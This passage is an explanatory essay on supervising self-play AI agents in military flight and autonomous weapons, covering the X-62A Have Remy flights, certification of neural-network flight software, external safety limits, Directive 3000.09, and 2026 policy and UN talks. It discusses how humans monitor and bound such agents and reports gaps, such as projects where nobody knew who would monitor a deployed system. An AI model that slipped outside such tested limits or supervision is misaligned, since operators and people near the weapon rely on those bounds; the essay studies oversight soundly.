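Schut and colleagues suggest in the 2023 version of their paper that human chess players often simplify a winning position to reduce the risk of a mistake. AlphaZero's training did not reward quick wins, and it sometimes chose slow ones that are hard to follow. If a simpler route also wins, a rule that favours it makes the program easier to check and barely weakens its play. In a close position, the same rule could make the program lose.

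Predictability makes an agent easier to supervise, but it also helps an opponent. A poker program that always bet the same way with the same hand would be easy to beat. The supervisor needs to know the range of possible consequences in advance, not each action. For example, an agent flying a fighter can vary its turns unpredictably while keeping its altitude and distance from other aircraft within known limits.

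The argument for restricting unfamiliar behaviour is strongest where a fault can kill someone and realistic tests are scarce. The opponents or physics in self-play may have differed from those the agent meets in use, and a person may not recognise the resulting mistake in time. Familiar actions have a record of human use, though a new agent may still use them at the wrong moment.

The argument for allowing unfamiliar actions is that most of them may be sound, and an agent limited to what people do may offer little beyond faster reactions. During the Have Remy flights, an agent turned the X-62A in a way that a pilot normally would not. Engineers could let it happen and study the result because a safety crew was on board and the missile was simulated. Dharna and colleagues favour combining this capacity for discovery with well-defined objectives, rigorous checks and human judgement.

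Letting an agent take unfamiliar actions within tested limits seems the better policy when the limits guard against the worst outcomes and the team can measure the others. A fighter exercise can meet these conditions, but a car among pedestrians meets them less well because much of what people expect from it is hard to express as a limit.

### Certifying flight software

Existing methods for certifying aircraft software are suited to programs in which engineers can trace each requirement to specific code, but a neural network has no line of code for each decision. In April 2024, Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told reporters that there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Breaking Defense adds that such flights had long been a difficult subject because a machine's reasoning is opaque.

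By July 2026, a human-supervised agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet. But these flights don't show that the problem Valpiani described has been solved, because permission for a supervised test is different from certification for routine use.

Limits enforced outside the network could make certification easier, because authorities could examine a small, conventional program that keeps the aircraft safe whatever the network commands. That program would still have to cover every serious hazard, and certifying it wouldn't show that the agent would complete its mission.

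### Rules for autonomous weapons

In the United States, the main policy on supervising autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An agent that flew an aircraft while a person chose each target would therefore seem to be semi-autonomous, even if its manoeuvres were strange.

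The directive requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the phrase has no agreed definition. The US government said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The standard doesn't require an operator to be in constant control. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) describes procedures meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area and allow someone to end their use. The last two are external limits of the kind described above. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

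A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Gallego's letter raises the concern that a quick revision could shorten testing or weaken human judgement over the use of force.

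NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision to the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them instead of starting them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News, which wrote the report, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If such systems are adopted, more people will face the problem in the base-rate example, with less time to decide.

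A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, offers some evidence about whether military projects plan for this work. It covered officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the 10 projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey did not measure how well anyone supervises an agent.

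The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons. Since 2021, it has urged states to prohibit those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that it also wants a ban on using autonomous weapons against people and called for states to draft binding rules within a year. According to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, one of its concerns is that such weapons might not recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers.

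UN talks in Geneva in November 2026 ended without binding rules. Nearly 100 countries had wanted to adopt them quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The participants agreed to spend two more years developing an agreement, which may be voluntary.

A ban on weapons with unpredictable effects would not necessarily exclude an agent that makes unpredictable moves. People might be able to foresee a weapon's effects without predicting each move if tested limits fixed where it could go, how long it could operate and what it could attack. A self-play agent that chose targets would be much harder to justify under such a rule, because it would train against copies of itself that were also trained to win, and so would probably encounter few surrenders.
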